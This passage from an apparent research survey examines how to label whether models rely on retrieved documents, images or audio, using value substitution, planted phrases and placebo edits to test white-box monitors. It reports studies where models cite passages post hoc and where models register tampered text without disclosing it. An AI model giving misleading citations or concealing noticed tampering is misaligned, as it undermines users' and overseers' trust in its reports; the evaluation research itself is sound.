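Vision-language models often answer confidently about images they were not given. Ben-Levi and colleagues wanted to know whether the same behavior, which they call a mirage, occurs when the image is present. They could not tell from the answer alone, so they used a proxy. A response counts as a mirage if the model gives the same answer without the image and the two responses have similar wording (cosine similarity above 0.7 between their word counts). It counts as a non-mirage if the model, without the image, responds that it cannot see one.

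Both labels can be wrong about image use. A model might read "pneumonia" off an X-ray and also guess "pneumonia" without one. The non-mirage label depends on how readily the model says that an image is missing. If the model confidently gives a different answer without the image, Ben-Levi and colleagues call the case ambiguous and exclude it, even though removing the image changed the answer. They also tried two other labeling schemes and dropped them because the probes became much less accurate, which is a weak reason to choose labels that are meant to test the probes.

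To control for wording, the study used a language model to rephrase each question four times, then looked for questions where one version produced a mirage and another did not. Probes with the simplest linear design, trained on such pairs, were right 65 to 75 percent of the time on the smaller model, Ovis2.5-2B, and 57 to 72 percent on Qwen3-32B-VL. A classifier given only the response text was right 58 to 67 percent of the time on Ovis and 45 to 59 percent on Qwen. Without the pairing, the text classifier was sometimes more accurate than the probes, for example 77 versus 61 percent on radiology questions with Qwen. Probes given the difference between hidden states with and without the image were up to 98 percent accurate, but they use the same comparison that defines the label.

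*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026), which studies whether answers are correct, gives a further reason for caution. Ten simple features of the answer text matched or beat hidden-state probes, and heuristic labels created an apparent signal that persisted in transfer tests. Ben-Levi and colleagues describe their central claim as correlational and leave causal validation to future work.

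Jung and Wang measured attention instead. Their "visual attention mass" is the total attention weight on the image just before the model writes its first word, and their "sharpness" measures how concentrated that attention is. Adding accurate retrieved text lowered both. Mass fell partly because attention weights sum to 1 and the added text takes a share. More surprisingly, both measures looked the same whether the model went on to answer correctly or abandoned a correct answer for a wrong one.

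Jung and Wang infer that models effectively ignore the image even when they succeed, but the result is equally compatible with attention mass being a poor measure of image use. Changing the image while keeping the text fixed could distinguish these explanations, whereas adding text cannot. Their repair method, which restores attention to the image and reduces it on distracting text, corrected some answers, so attention probably has some effect on the answers.

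### Labels built from what a model knows

Brink and colleagues come closest to a causal test. They take a name from a Wikipedia passage and check in three ways whether the model can produce it without the passage. If it can, they delete the name throughout, so the model has to recall it. If it cannot, they leave the name in place and delete a different one, so that the deletion alone does not reveal the class. The resulting dataset, AttriWiki, has more than 24,000 examples for each of three open models.

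A linear probe on the first generated word scored 0.91 to 0.92 on macro-F1, which weights both classes equally and is 1 for a perfect classifier. Classifiers given only the passages scored 0.65 to 0.68, so the wording carries some information about the class. The probe's score fell to 0.72 when an unrelated passage happened to contain the answer. On planted false statements, where the answer shows which source the model followed, the probe scored 0.77 to 0.81. An earlier probe trained on such conflicts between sources scored 0.64 to 0.76.

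The probe might be detecting familiarity, because the memory class contains only names the model knows. Brink and colleagues address this possibility with questions that the model could answer from either source. The probe assigned 87 percent of these to the passage, which a pure familiarity detector would not do. But nobody knows the right percentage for these questions, which are also the ordinary case. As with the iPhone question, the passage and the model's memory agree.

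Brink and colleagues argue that conflict items don't separate the source of an answer from the way a model resolves a disagreement. This is a good reason not to train a probe only on conflict items, but a weaker reason not to test on them, because a planted answer is one of the few whose source a tester can know.

### Why causal labels are rare

The simplest explanation is that support labels already exist. The table backs this up, since all nine rows that lack a comparison between inputs use RAGTruth. RAGTruth also includes the answers, so Rathmayr and colleagues could fit each probe in 14 to 50 minutes without generating any text.

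Causal labels require new runs, which is an obstacle for anyone starting from RAGTruth. Its answers come from 2023 models, and *SIRIN* has to run them through a different model because the original hidden states are unavailable. New runs are less of an obstacle for Ridder and colleagues, who already generated 18,492 answers to prompts with and without the key passage and could derive causal labels by comparing them. Causal labels might change little in their data, because they chose facts that postdate the answering models' training, so a model that states one correctly probably got it from the passage.

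A further difficulty is that the evidence can agree with what a model remembers. This is why researchers cannot simply collect causal labels from ordinary questions, and why Brink and colleagues had to sort names by what each model knew. Ben-Levi and colleagues found too few non-mirages, so they had to drop one model and one set of questions from their main results. But conflict passages solve much of this problem for text, and Kuleshova and colleagues already had them.

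White-box research is largely restricted to open models, and all the models in OpenHalDet are open. Researchers can still change an input and run an open model again. The restriction helps explain the stand-in models in four rows of the table, where the developers wanted detectors that also work for closed systems.

The effort of editing images may also matter, but two multimodal rows are weak evidence. Both rows fit this explanation because neither team edited the contents of an image. Ben-Levi and colleagues removed the whole image, and Jung and Wang added text.

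### When a support label is enough

Many of these developers were not trying to measure reliance. Rathmayr and colleagues want to catch statements that the documents do not support, and human support labels are the right test for that. A hospital that checks summaries against patient records needs to know whether each sentence is in the record, regardless of how the model produced it. Causal labels could even be harmful here, because a detector trained on them might flag accurate, well-supported sentences.

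Detectors for this purpose may not need hidden states either. On one question-answering set in *SIRIN*, probes reached 0.784, while a language model fine-tuned to judge the text reached 0.870. In OpenHalDet, which labels correctness, white-box detectors averaged 0.659 on Llama-3.2-3B, slightly below the 0.661 for text-only detectors, although the best individual detector was white-box.

The defense does not apply to a detector whose developers present its score as a measure of context use, as Kuleshova and colleagues do with the dark-space ratio. Such a detector can score lower against support labels because it correctly identifies answers that did not use the documents. Suppose there are 100 unsupported answers, none of which used the documents, and 100 supported ones, of which the model recalled 30 from memory. A perfect detector of reliance would flag all 100 unsupported answers and the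 30 recalled ones. Its AUROC against the support labels would be ½ + ½ × (1 − 0.3) = 0.85, while a detector that only compared the answer with the documents could score 1.

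## Replacing a fact in the retrieved text

Value substitution produces a causal label by replacing a fact in the retrieved passages, such as changing the iPhone's launch year from 2007 to 2004, and checking which version the model then gives. The method began as entity substitution in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues, 2021), which replaced the answer in a passage with another name, date or number. For example, "Germany" became "Taiwan" in a passage about the United States declaring war in 1917. The paper then counted how often models gave the original answer, the substitute or something else.

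### The procedure

Abbas and colleagues apply the method to cited answers in five steps.

1. Ask the question with the retrieved passages, and find a value (usually a year) that appears in both the answer and the passages. Skip the question if its own wording contains the value.
2. Choose a false value of the same kind.
3. Replace the true value everywhere in the passages and their titles.
4. Ask the question again with the same prompt, making the model pick its most likely word at every step.
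5. Label the claim "context" if the model gives the false value and "memory" if it gives the true one. Discard the case if it gives neither.

A false year is easy to choose because almost any year fits the sentence, but names take more care. The pipeline in *Faithfulness-QA* (2026) replaces each entity with one of the same type, such as a person with another person, from a bank of 76,953. Matching types helps keep the sentence grammatical, but the result can still be nonsense. In one of Longpre and colleagues' examples, the fashion designer Mary Quant guards the gates of heaven. In *RAG-Stress* (2026), Zhou, Chen and colleagues had annotators check whether 1,000 edited passages supported the new answer, kept the relation between the facts intact, read fluently, and left out the old answer. The annotators passed 88.1 percent on all four checks, so about one edit in eight had a fault that could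 make its label unreliable.

The fact also has to be replaced in every retrieved passage. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) tests partial editing on questions whose answers did not occur in the model's training set. With half of the passages edited, the model gave the original answer 46 percent of the time and the substitute 28 percent. With all of them edited, it stopped giving the original answer and gave the substitute 68 percent of the time. A tester who edited only half of the passages would have concluded that the model remembered answers it had actually read in the unedited ones.

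### How often six models answered from memory

Abbas and colleagues tested five sizes of Qwen2.5 and one Llama model on 800 factual questions from the ASQA dataset, each with five retrieved passages. By default, they moved dates by 18 to 40 years.

| Model | Decided claims | From memory | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 498 | 6 | 1.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 417 | 27 | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 456 | 38 | 8.3% |
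| Qwen2.5-7B | 426 | 35 | 8.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 420 | 56 | 13.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 446 | 70 | 15.7% |

The share rises with size within the Qwen family, although the trend is clear only between the smallest models and the largest. Model family matters at least as much as size, since Llama's rate is nearly twice that of the Qwen model closest in size. In the four models with 3 billion parameters or more, 89 to 100 percent of the claims from memory had a citation, much like the claims from context, so the presence of a citation is almost no help in determining where a claim came from.

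These rates depend heavily on how far the tester moves the date. On Qwen2.5-7B, the share of answers from memory was 4.6 percent when the date moved by 2 to 5 years, 8.2 percent at the default distance and 16.3 percent at 120 to 200 years. On the 14B model, the shares at the same distances were 8.5, 13.3 and 17.6 percent. It is reasonable for a model to reject a passage that places a recent event two centuries ago, so Abbas and colleagues suggest that the test measures resistance to contradicting evidence. A shift of 2 to 5 years comes closest to measuring only the source of the answer. The rate on the 7B model also rose from 5.4 to 12.6 percent when the prompt included four worked examples instead of none. The number of retrieved passages made no clear difference.

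The undecided cases make the estimate more uncertain than the confidence intervals indicate. Suppose a fifth of the answers are undecided, roughly the share that Abbas and colleagues discarded, and 8.2 percent of the rest come from memory. The true share of all answers that come from memory is then 6.6 percent if none of the undecided ones do, and 26.6 percent if all of them do.

Almost all the answers that gave both dates and objected to the source came from the largest Qwen model, the 14B, which produced 140 of them, while the 7B model produced one. Some planted dates were in the future, which would make them easy to object to, but the 14B model still objected in 7.9 percent of records when the date moved by only 2 to 5 years. These answers were counted as "context". Excluding them would raise the 14B model's memory rate from 13.3 to 20.0 percent, above Llama's.

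### Checking the labels

In a first round of checks, human annotators disagreed with the automatic labels on 18 of 97 claims. Fifteen of those disagreements came from the unedited passage titles described earlier. The correction lowered the rate on the 7B model and also on two others, from 12.4 to 6.5 percent on Qwen2.5-1.5B and from 22.3 to 15.7 percent on Llama. On a set of questions with long lists of answers, the rate fell from 16.2 to 2.4 percent.

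Before the correction, the five rates that Abbas and colleagues measured all lay between 12 and 22 percent because the measurements shared a fault. The researchers mistook this agreement for a stable finding. Similar results on several datasets are therefore weak evidence that a label is valid if the same program edited all the datasets.

In a second round, three annotators judged 120 answers from the 14B model, seeing the edited passages but not the automatic labels. Their majority verdict agreed with the labels 82.8 percent of the time, while pairs of annotators agreed with each other 75 to 81 percent of the time. Of the 20 disagreements with the labels, 18 were claims that the program labeled "context" and the annotators attributed to memory. In 15 of these, the model had followed the passage but disputed it. Most of the disagreement is thus about how to classify an answer that contains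 both dates, and a separate label for such answers can resolve this in a test set.

### Ten detectors on the same claims

Abbas and colleagues used these labels to compare ten ways of detecting answers from memory. In most cases, they reimplemented the quantity that a published method computes instead of running the original software.

| What the method measures | Mean AUROC over six models |
|---|---|
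| Change in the model's predictions at the disputed value when the passages are added | 0.79 |
| The same kind of change, measured over the whole sentence or answer | 0.67 to 0.70 |
| Effect of removing or isolating passages | 0.59 to 0.67 |
| Whether a passage entails the claim | 0.51 |
| Margin between the likelihoods of memory and context | 0.46 |

The best methods compare a model's predictions with and without the retrieved page. If the model is unsure of "2007" without the page and confident with it, the page probably supplied the year. The page changes the predictions very little when the model is already confident. Averaging over a sentence makes the difference harder to see, because only about one word in a dozen carries the disputed fact.

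Removing a passage works less well than replacing a fact. Abbas and colleagues suggest that removal weakens support for every possible answer instead of forcing a choice between two, and that it changes little when other passages give the same fact. They also ran ContextCite, a published removal method, in its original form on the 7B model, where it scored 0.507.

The result for entailment is harder to interpret. An entailment checker judges whether a passage supports a claim, and it should do well here because an answer from memory contradicts the edited passages. On Qwen2.5-7B, none of the 35 answers from memory cited a passage containing the claimed value, while 96.5 percent of the cited answers from context did. A plain text search for the year would therefore have separated the two groups almost perfectly, yet the checker gave the answers from memory the higher average score. Abbas and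 colleagues argue that a model answering from memory picks a citation that agrees with it. That is a good explanation for ordinary pages, where memory and page give the same date, but not for edited passages that contradict the remembered date. The checkers probably overlooked the changed number, and three other entailment models did little better.

Signals from the model's predictions with the passages present were also close to chance, at 0.46 to 0.58 on five of the six models. Once the page is in the prompt, the model is confident either way. Abbas and colleagues conclude that a detector reading the model's state while it answers measures the wrong quantity. This goes too far, because they tested only output probabilities, not hidden states or attention. Brink and colleagues' AttriWiki probe, which reads a hidden state with the passage present, did fairly well on planted false statements,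 so hidden states may well contain information that the final probabilities lack.

Even the best detector is not ready for use. The scores in the table assume that it is told which word is in dispute. When it had to search all the numbers in an answer, its AUROC on the 7B model fell from 0.760 to 0.668. Because answers from memory are also rare, at most 45 percent of flagged claims came from memory, on any model and at any cut-off.

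### Knowing a fact and using it

Abbas and colleagues also asked the model each question without any passages, to find out which values it could produce unaided. The combined results for Qwen2.5-7B are as follows.

| | Followed the edited passages | Kept the true value |
|---|---|---|
| Could give the value without passages | 191 | 29 |
| Could not | 199 | 6 |

Of the 35 answers the model gave from memory, 29 concerned facts it could give unaided. It could also give another 191 facts unaided, but it did not answer from memory for those.

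Because of this pattern, a detector can score above chance without measuring use. A detector that flagged every claim whose value the model can give unaided would flag 83 percent of the answers from memory (29 of 35) and 49 percent of the answers from context (191 of 390), for an AUROC of ½ + ½ × (0.83 − 0.49) = 0.67. The actual detector reached 0.776 on this model, but only 0.651 among the claims that the model could give unaided. Abbas and colleagues conclude that their signal measures what the model knew rather than what it used. In ordinary retrieval, where pages mostly agree with the model's memory, such a detector would flag well-known facts even if the model had taken them from the page.

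The same gap affects a method that uses hidden states. In *The Attribution Blind Spot*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) compared nine models' hidden states with and without a passage, and reached AUROCs of 0.71 to 0.95. They labeled each passage by whether it was probably in the training data, based on whether the Wikipedia text dated from before March 2017 or after February 2018. This label is an even less direct measure of which source an answer used than whether the model can state the fact, and they say explicitly that their method does not certify the source. Value substitution could test which source the model used.

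### Planting words to attract a citation

Wallat and colleagues tested citations without replacing any facts. They took a short phrase from an answer by Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model built to give cited answers, and appended it to a passage that the model had not cited for that phrase. If the model then cited the altered passage for the phrase, they counted the citation as post-rationalized, because an appended phrase such as "Emperor penguin" does not support the answer by itself. This happened in 12 percent of cases with a random passage, 57 percent with a relevant passage the model had not cited at all, and 55 percent with a passage it had cited for something else.

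In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B and three search agents trained from it. In one case, the model named Heath Ledger as the Joker and cited an article about him. Khan and Bhuyan then appended "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, and the model gave the same answer but cited the summary instead.

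They also ran the same passages without the planted words and subtracted the result, a control the original experiment lacked. For a relevant, uncited passage, the control is necessarily zero because deleting the planted words restores the original input. The rates for Qwen2.5-7B were 14.0 and 14.8 percent of citations on two sets of questions answered from Wikipedia, 9.1 percent on a third Wikipedia set, and only 2.9 percent on a set of web texts.

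The control matters most for passages the model already cites elsewhere. If any citation of the altered passage counts, the rate is 79 to 90 percent with the planted words and 100 percent without them. The rate without them is 100 percent because the testers chose these passages because they already had a citation. If only citations attached to the claim in question count, the rate is 11 to 20 percent. The search agents did no better than the model they came from, which is unsurprising because their training did not reward accurate citations.

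Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge another possible interpretation of a moved citation. After the planting, the passage contains words from the claim, so a model told to cite the passages might reasonably cite it. Khan and Bhuyan did not check by hand how often this interpretation is correct.

White-box evidence suggests that shallow matching plays a part. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (van Dort and Heuss, 2026) copied internal activity in Llama-3.1-8B between runs with a relevant and an irrelevant document, and measured which parts changed the model's tendency to open a citation. The decision to cite relied heavily on whether the document and the question named the same entity. Strengthening the parts involved restored over 90 percent of missing citations with almost no effect on the answers, so citing and answering are at least partly separate processes. However, the irrelevant documents were all about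 other entities, so a matching name was the obvious cue. Testing a document about the right entity but the wrong fact would show whether the model uses anything besides the name.

### Why the rates differ

The control is zero for the type of passage that gave both figures, so it does not explain the drop from 57 percent to 14 percent. Wallat and colleagues counted only cases in which the phrase reappeared in the new answer, while Khan and Bhuyan counted all cases. In Khan and Bhuyan's data, the phrase reappears at least 60 percent of the time even without planting, so the same filter would probably raise their 14 percent to no more than about 23 percent. Much of the remaining gap may come from the citation format. Command R+ can cite several passages for one phrase, so it can cite the planted passage alongside the original. Khan and Bhuyan allowed exactly one citation per sentence, so the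 planted passage had to replace the original. The studies also used different models, and neither separated these causes.

Abbas and colleagues' rate of 1.2 to 15.7 percent instead measures how often the answer ignores a changed fact. A model can read the answer in one passage and cite another, as may have happened in the Heath Ledger example. It can also recall an answer and cite a passage that supports it. Neither rate can therefore be used to estimate the other.

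Studies that all replace facts disagree even more. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) put one false sentence before each of 450 questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the sentence 99.1 percent of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4 percent. In *RAG-Stress*, GPT-5.6 adopted the false answer in only about 20 percent of cases and Claude Opus 4.6 in about 16 percent, although the prompt made the documents the main source of truth even if they seemed mistaken.

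Jeripity Venkata attributes such disagreements to three different situations, or regimes:

- The model receives only a document and a question. Here the quality of the document should matter most.
- The model has already committed itself to an answer when it receives the document. Claude's rate of following the false sentence fell to 85.1 percent and GPT-5.5's to 84.0 percent. Well-known facts resisted more: Llama 4 Maverick followed the sentence for 84.6 percent of the most obscure facts and 53.8 percent of the most famous.
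- The instructions state which source to trust. Told to use only the document, all five models followed it essentially every time. Told to use their own knowledge, they followed it in 6 to 71 percent of cases.

The evidence for the second and third regimes is good because Jeripity Venkata varied the conversation and the instructions while keeping the facts the same. Zhou and colleagues likewise found that models adopted the false answer 11 to 14 percentage points more often when told to prioritize the documents than when allowed to rely on prior knowledge.

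Drawing on a comparison of older studies, Jeripity Venkata argues that models in the first regime resist edited passages because the surrounding text still fits the original answer, whereas a freshly written passage has no such inconsistency. This could help explain the low rates in *RAG-Stress*, which leaves the rest of the passage unchanged, but neither study tested it directly. Familiarity also matters. When one model trained by Longpre and colleagues gave either the original or the substitute answer, it gave the original 29.5 percent of the time on its training questions and 1.5 percent of the time on questions whose answers were new to it.

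Anyone who reports a rate of "answers from memory" should therefore also report the prompt, the type of edit and the selection of questions.

### What a substitution label certifies

A substitution label is strong evidence about the run with the edited passages if the tester removed every trace of the true value. A white-box monitor should therefore read the model's activity during that run.

The label is much weaker evidence about the original run, in which the page and the model's memory agreed. On Qwen2.5-7B, the share of "memory" labels rises by almost 12 points as the false date moves farther from the true one, so for roughly one claim in nine the label also depends on which false year the tester picks. Testing false years at several distances would identify these claims. Testers would also need reworded copies of the passage to tell whether a monitor's score changes because of the new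 fact or because of the editing itself.

Coverage is also limited. Abbas and colleagues could edit a value in about 70 percent of the ASQA answers but in only 16.5 percent of long explanations, where dates and numbers are rarer. The label applies only to the edited value, because a model might take a year from the page and recall the rest of the sentence from memory.

Even with good labels, a dataset can be a poor test if it contains only the clearest cases: facts that the model could not give unaided and took from the edited passages, and facts that it could give unaided and did not change. A monitor could score perfectly on such a set by detecting whether the model could give the fact unaided. The set must therefore also contain many facts that the model could give unaided but for which it still followed the edited passages. Its builder should report the monitor's score separately for all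 the facts that the model could give unaided. For Qwen2.5-7B, these split into 191 claims on one side of the comparison and only 29 on the other, so a precise score would require several times as many questions as the 800 that Abbas and colleagues used.

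## Separating the effect of the changed fact from the effect of editing

Replacing 2007 with 2004 on the iPhone page changes a fact, but it also changes the string of characters the model reads and makes the page conflict with what the model learned about the phone in training. Rewriting a sentence, repainting part of a photo or splicing a new sound into a recording makes even more unintended changes. If the model's answer then changes, the cause could be the new fact or any of the other changes.

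Epidemiologists call an intervention a compound treatment when it bundles the factor of interest with whatever carries it. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) applies the term to edited prompts. A tester who wants to know how a patient's gender affects a model's diagnosis could swap the pronouns or change the word "male" to "female". The model may respond differently to these two edits, so the effect of gender has no single value until the tester specifies which edit to use.

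Editing the evidence can cause three problems. The model may react to any change at all, or it may detect that the evidence was edited and respond to that instead of to the new fact. Either reaction makes the labels misleading. The monitor may also learn to recognize edited inputs, which can inflate its score even if every label is right.

### A gender swap against a paraphrase

Yang and colleagues took 919 diagnosis questions from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, leaving out those where gender matters clinically. When they swapped every gendered word, an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model changed 14.9 percent of its answers. When they instead left gender alone and had another model paraphrase one sentence in each question, changing about the same share of the text, 14.1 percent of the answers changed. The difference of 0.8 points is well within chance (p = 0.27), so the first result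 alone is not good evidence of gender bias.

A 70-billion-parameter model changed 7.4 percent of its answers after the gender swap and 6.0 percent after the paraphrase (p = 0.04). Gender probably has a small effect on this model, but a tester who had not run the paraphrases would have overstated it about fivefold.

Yang and colleagues also reanalyzed MedPerturb, a dataset whose creators had concluded that models are sensitive to patients' gender and style of writing. It has 100 patient descriptions, three yes-or-no questions about the care each patient needs, and four edits: swapping gender, removing it, adding hedges such as "maybe", and adding colorful language such as "really". With two Llama models and five measures of change, this gives 120 tests. Only 5 remained significant when the baseline was a length-matched paraphrase, all for colorful language on the smaller model. Even those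 5 are a little doubtful, because the colorful edits were often so extensive that no paraphrase could match them, so some of the baseline edits were too small.

Longer edits change more answers. When the smaller model was asked whether patients could manage at home, paraphrasing 5 percent of the text changed 6 percent of its answers, and paraphrasing 60 percent changed 14 percent.

Asking the same question several times is not an adequate substitute for a paraphrase, because it measures only the randomness in the model's choice of words. Of 24 combinations of edit, question and model, 14 had effects larger than this randomness, but only 2 of those also beat the paraphrase baseline. (The two comparisons use different statistics, so the drop is not exact.)

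These results mean that the original measurements could not distinguish an effect of gender from an effect of editing. They do not rule out an effect of gender, because the MedPerturb samples are small and some paraphrases may have changed the meaning slightly, which would raise the baseline.

### The paired test

Let e and e′ again be the original and the edited evidence, let e″ be the placebo, and let d measure how far the model's answer probabilities move between two versions. For each question i, the test takes the difference

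Δᵢ = d(eᵢ, eᵢ′) − d(eᵢ, eᵢ″)

and a one-sided paired t-test checks whether its average is above zero. Some questions are much easier to unsettle than others, and comparing each question with itself removes most of that variation.

One choice for d is the Jensen-Shannon divergence. If P and Q are the probabilities before and after the edit and M is their average, it is

½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), where KL(P‖M) = Σ P log₂(P/M).

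The divergence is 0 if the probabilities are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. Suppose an edit lowers the probability of "yes" from 95 to 85 percent. The divergence is about 0.02, but the answer is still "yes", so the edit doesn't add to a count of changed answers. Such counts are especially weak when nearly all answers are the same. On one MedPerturb question, the smaller model answered "yes" in 99 of 100 cases, and small edits changed almost none of them. In simulations with effects of known size, Yang and colleagues found that probability measures detected moderate effects that the counts nearly always missed. These measures do require access to the model's probabilities.

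A real bias remains after comparison with the paraphrase baseline. Yang and colleagues asked Qwen3-32B whether each of 4,472 biographies described a professor or a nurse. Changing a biography's gender to female multiplied the odds of "professor" by about 0.6. But it changed the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrasing did, because the model was usually too confident for a shift of this size to change its answer. A tester who looked only at the answers might have judged the bias negligible.

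The direction of the shift mattered here, and the divergence ignores it. This weakens another of the paper's results, on 70 scenarios in which a model recommends for or against a person. On the larger Llama model, describing the person as Black instead of white raised the log-odds of "yes" by 1.00 on average, but neither this nor any of 13 other demographic changes exceeded the paraphrase baseline. The test does not distinguish a consistent shift in one direction, which a demographic effect would produce, from equally large shifts in random directions, which paraphrases could produce.

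### From a corrected rate to a label for each case

A paraphrase baseline can correct the overall rate of changed answers for the effect of editing, but a test set for monitors needs a label for every case. On MedQA, the smaller model changed about 137 answers after the gender swap and 130 after the paraphrase. Comparing these totals cannot show which of the 137 answers changed because of gender.

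Repeated sampling helps isolate the effect of a changed fact. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) sampled 30 responses before and after each edit. In one case, a model misdescribed a function's return value in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". They count an edit as having an effect if it moves the rate of a behavior by at least 50 percentage points, and as having none if it moves the rate by at most 15, and they exclude anything in between. They also filter out edits that change several things at once, and behaviors that shift with any small rewording, such as a story's hero changing from Sarah to Anna.

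A distinctive planted answer such as 2004 also helps, because an answer that changed through general instability could be almost any year. But on a yes-or-no question, any change produces the other answer. Placebo edits therefore matter most when there are few possible answers, when the tester deletes evidence instead of replacing it, and when the test examines a monitor's score, which has no planted value to match.

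### Replacing a bark with another bark

In *Beyond Answer Changes*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a particularly clean placebo edit for audio. They synthesized 600 ten-second soundscapes, each with background ambience, the sound that the question is about, and an unrelated sound at another moment. The model receives the clip and chooses which of two named sounds is present.

Suppose the options are a bark and a doorbell, and the clip contains a bark. One edit replaces the bark with a doorbell, so the correct answer changes. The placebo edit replaces the bark with a different bark, so the correct answer stays the same. Both edits cover the same interval and use the same loudness estimate and crossfade. Each question was asked twice, once with the options in each order, which gives 1,200 trials per edit and model.

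| Share of answers that changed (%) | Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | Fun-Audio-Chat-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound of the other class | 73.2 | 70.3 | 65.3 |
| Another recording of the same class | 12.3 | 12.5 | 15.7 |
| Unrelated sound removed | 5.5 | 7.1 | 7.5 |
| Stretch of background rewritten | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| Sham: same sound put back | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Whole clip silenced | 44.4 | 42.8 | 46.0 |
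| Gap between other class and same class (points) | 60.9 | 57.8 | 49.7 |

The gap in the last row is the effect of the sound's class after subtracting the effect of replacing a sound. It is positive for all 33 classes in every model.

The sham edit runs the original sound through the editing software and puts it back. It changed hardly any answers, so the software itself had little effect. The same-class edit changed far more answers than the sham did, probably because some barks are harder to recognize than others. On the largest Qwen model, a tester with only the sham as a baseline would have attributed 72.6 points to the change of class instead of 60.9. A sham is useful for finding faults in the editing process, but it cannot replace the same-class edit as a placebo.

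Replacing a bark with a doorbell might also change the waveform more than replacing it with another bark. To control for this, Wang and colleagues selected 236 soundscapes in which the two replacements were about equally far from the original acoustically. In this subset, the gap was 61.7 points for the larger Qwen model and 53.0 for the smaller, close to the results on the full set.

Silencing the clip changed fewer answers than inserting the wrong sound. With two answer options, a model that guesses at random when the clip is silent will still repeat its earlier answer half the time. Silencing can therefore make a model look less dependent on the audio than it is.

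The study measures direction with selective accuracy, which uses only trials where the model was right about both the original clip and the same-class edit (the placebo). This excludes cases where the model could not recognize the sound or answered wrongly after the placebo. In the remaining trials, the model named the inserted sound 73.7 to 81.9 percent of the time. But with only two options, a model that changed its answer had to name the inserted sound, so the measure is not really independent evidence about direction. A third option would make it more informative.

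The gap also depends on how well the model hears. Let a₀, a_s and a_d be the model's accuracy on the original, same-class and different-class clips. If success on the original were independent of success on the edited clips, the gap would be

(2a₀ − 1)(a_d + a_s − 1).

For the larger Qwen model, this is (2 × 0.882 − 1)(0.845 + 0.859 − 1) = 0.538, compared with the observed 0.609, so accuracy alone accounts for most of the gap. A small gap for a class of sound, such as Fun-Audio-Chat's 3.8 points on its worst class, may mean that the model cannot recognize the sound, not that it ignores the audio.

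### Placebo edits for text

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (*Better Answers, Weaker Evidence Control*, 2026) applied the same logic to questions about scientific papers. They made four versions of each paper: one that changed the correct answer, one that paraphrased the text, one that added irrelevant text of matched length, and one that removed the key evidence. They then trained a 4-billion-parameter model with on-policy distillation, in which a larger model gives feedback on answers the smaller model writes.

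Training raised accuracy from 49.0 to 52.4 percent on the original papers and from 48.7 to 51.9 percent on the paraphrases, which served as a placebo. On the papers with a changed answer, accuracy fell from 44.5 to 39.2 percent. If training had made the model worse at reading edited text in general, accuracy on the paraphrases should have fallen too. The increase on the paraphrases makes it much more likely that the model had become less responsive to the changed fact itself.

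Unlike a paraphrase, a substitution that dates the iPhone to 2004 makes the page false, and the model may react to the falsehood. As a second placebo, the tester can move a date on the page that is irrelevant to the question by three years and check that the answer is still 2007. Synthetic soundscapes avoid the problem because no model has learned which sound a newly made clip should contain.

### When the model notices the tampering

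The conflict tests described earlier found that some models openly object to a false document, but a model that raises no objection may still have registered the edit. *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026) swapped words in models' answers while the models were writing them. All 19 models assigned lower probability to the text after the swap, yet almost none reported any tampering. When a model mentioned an oddity, it attributed it to a typo, a joke or a mistake by the user. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) altered earlier parts of conversations and found that under 1 percent of continuations mentioned the changes, even from models that could identify the tampering when asked.

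Both studies changed the model's own words rather than documents supplied to it, so the exact rates may not apply to edited documents, but the risk for white-box monitors is still clear. A model may answer 2004 without comment even though something odd on the page has affected its hidden states and word probabilities. A monitor could pick up that effect and appear to detect use of the page.

### Keeping the evidence and changing the question

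Another way to avoid artifacts in the evidence is to keep its wording the same and change the question. In *Same Evidence, Different Target*, Kong and Li (2026) wrote 49 pairs of prompts with identical evidence but different questions. The evidence bears on only one of the two questions in each pair.

One pair concerns a study that mails reminders to install a smart meter to randomly chosen households, to estimate how meters affect electricity use. The method works only if the letters affect electricity use only through the meters. In both prompts, the evidence is that electricity use fell by 4.6 percent among households that could not install a meter, because the letters also contained tips on saving energy. One prompt asks about the method's assumption, which this evidence challenges. The other asks whether the letters affected electricity use by pressuring landlords to renovate. The evidence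 doesn't address that question, so the correct label is "wrong target". A model that responds only to whether the evidence sounds unfavorable will give both prompts the same label and fail the pair.

Kong and Li trained linear classifiers on the hidden states of three models, using separate prompts, and got both labels right in 18 to 21 of the 49 pairs. For Qwen2.5-7B, the count was 21 pairs with the full prompt and 0 without the evidence, so the questions alone did not reveal the labels. It was also 0 with only the evidence, but that is inevitable because the two prompts in each pair are then identical.

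The model's own highest-scoring answer was right for both prompts in only 4 pairs, so its hidden states contained information about whether the evidence was relevant that its answers mostly did not reflect. Kong and Li acknowledge that their classifiers do not establish that the model uses this information. A white-box monitor that detects information about the evidence in the hidden states can likewise be wrong to report that the answer depended on the evidence.

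This design also has a compound treatment, because changing the question changes its wording and, in some pairs, the background text. A paraphrased question would be the natural placebo. The design also yields normative labels, not causal ones. Its main advantage for testing monitors is that the evidence is unedited, so a tool cannot pass the test by detecting signs of editing in it.

### Catching a monitor that recognizes edits

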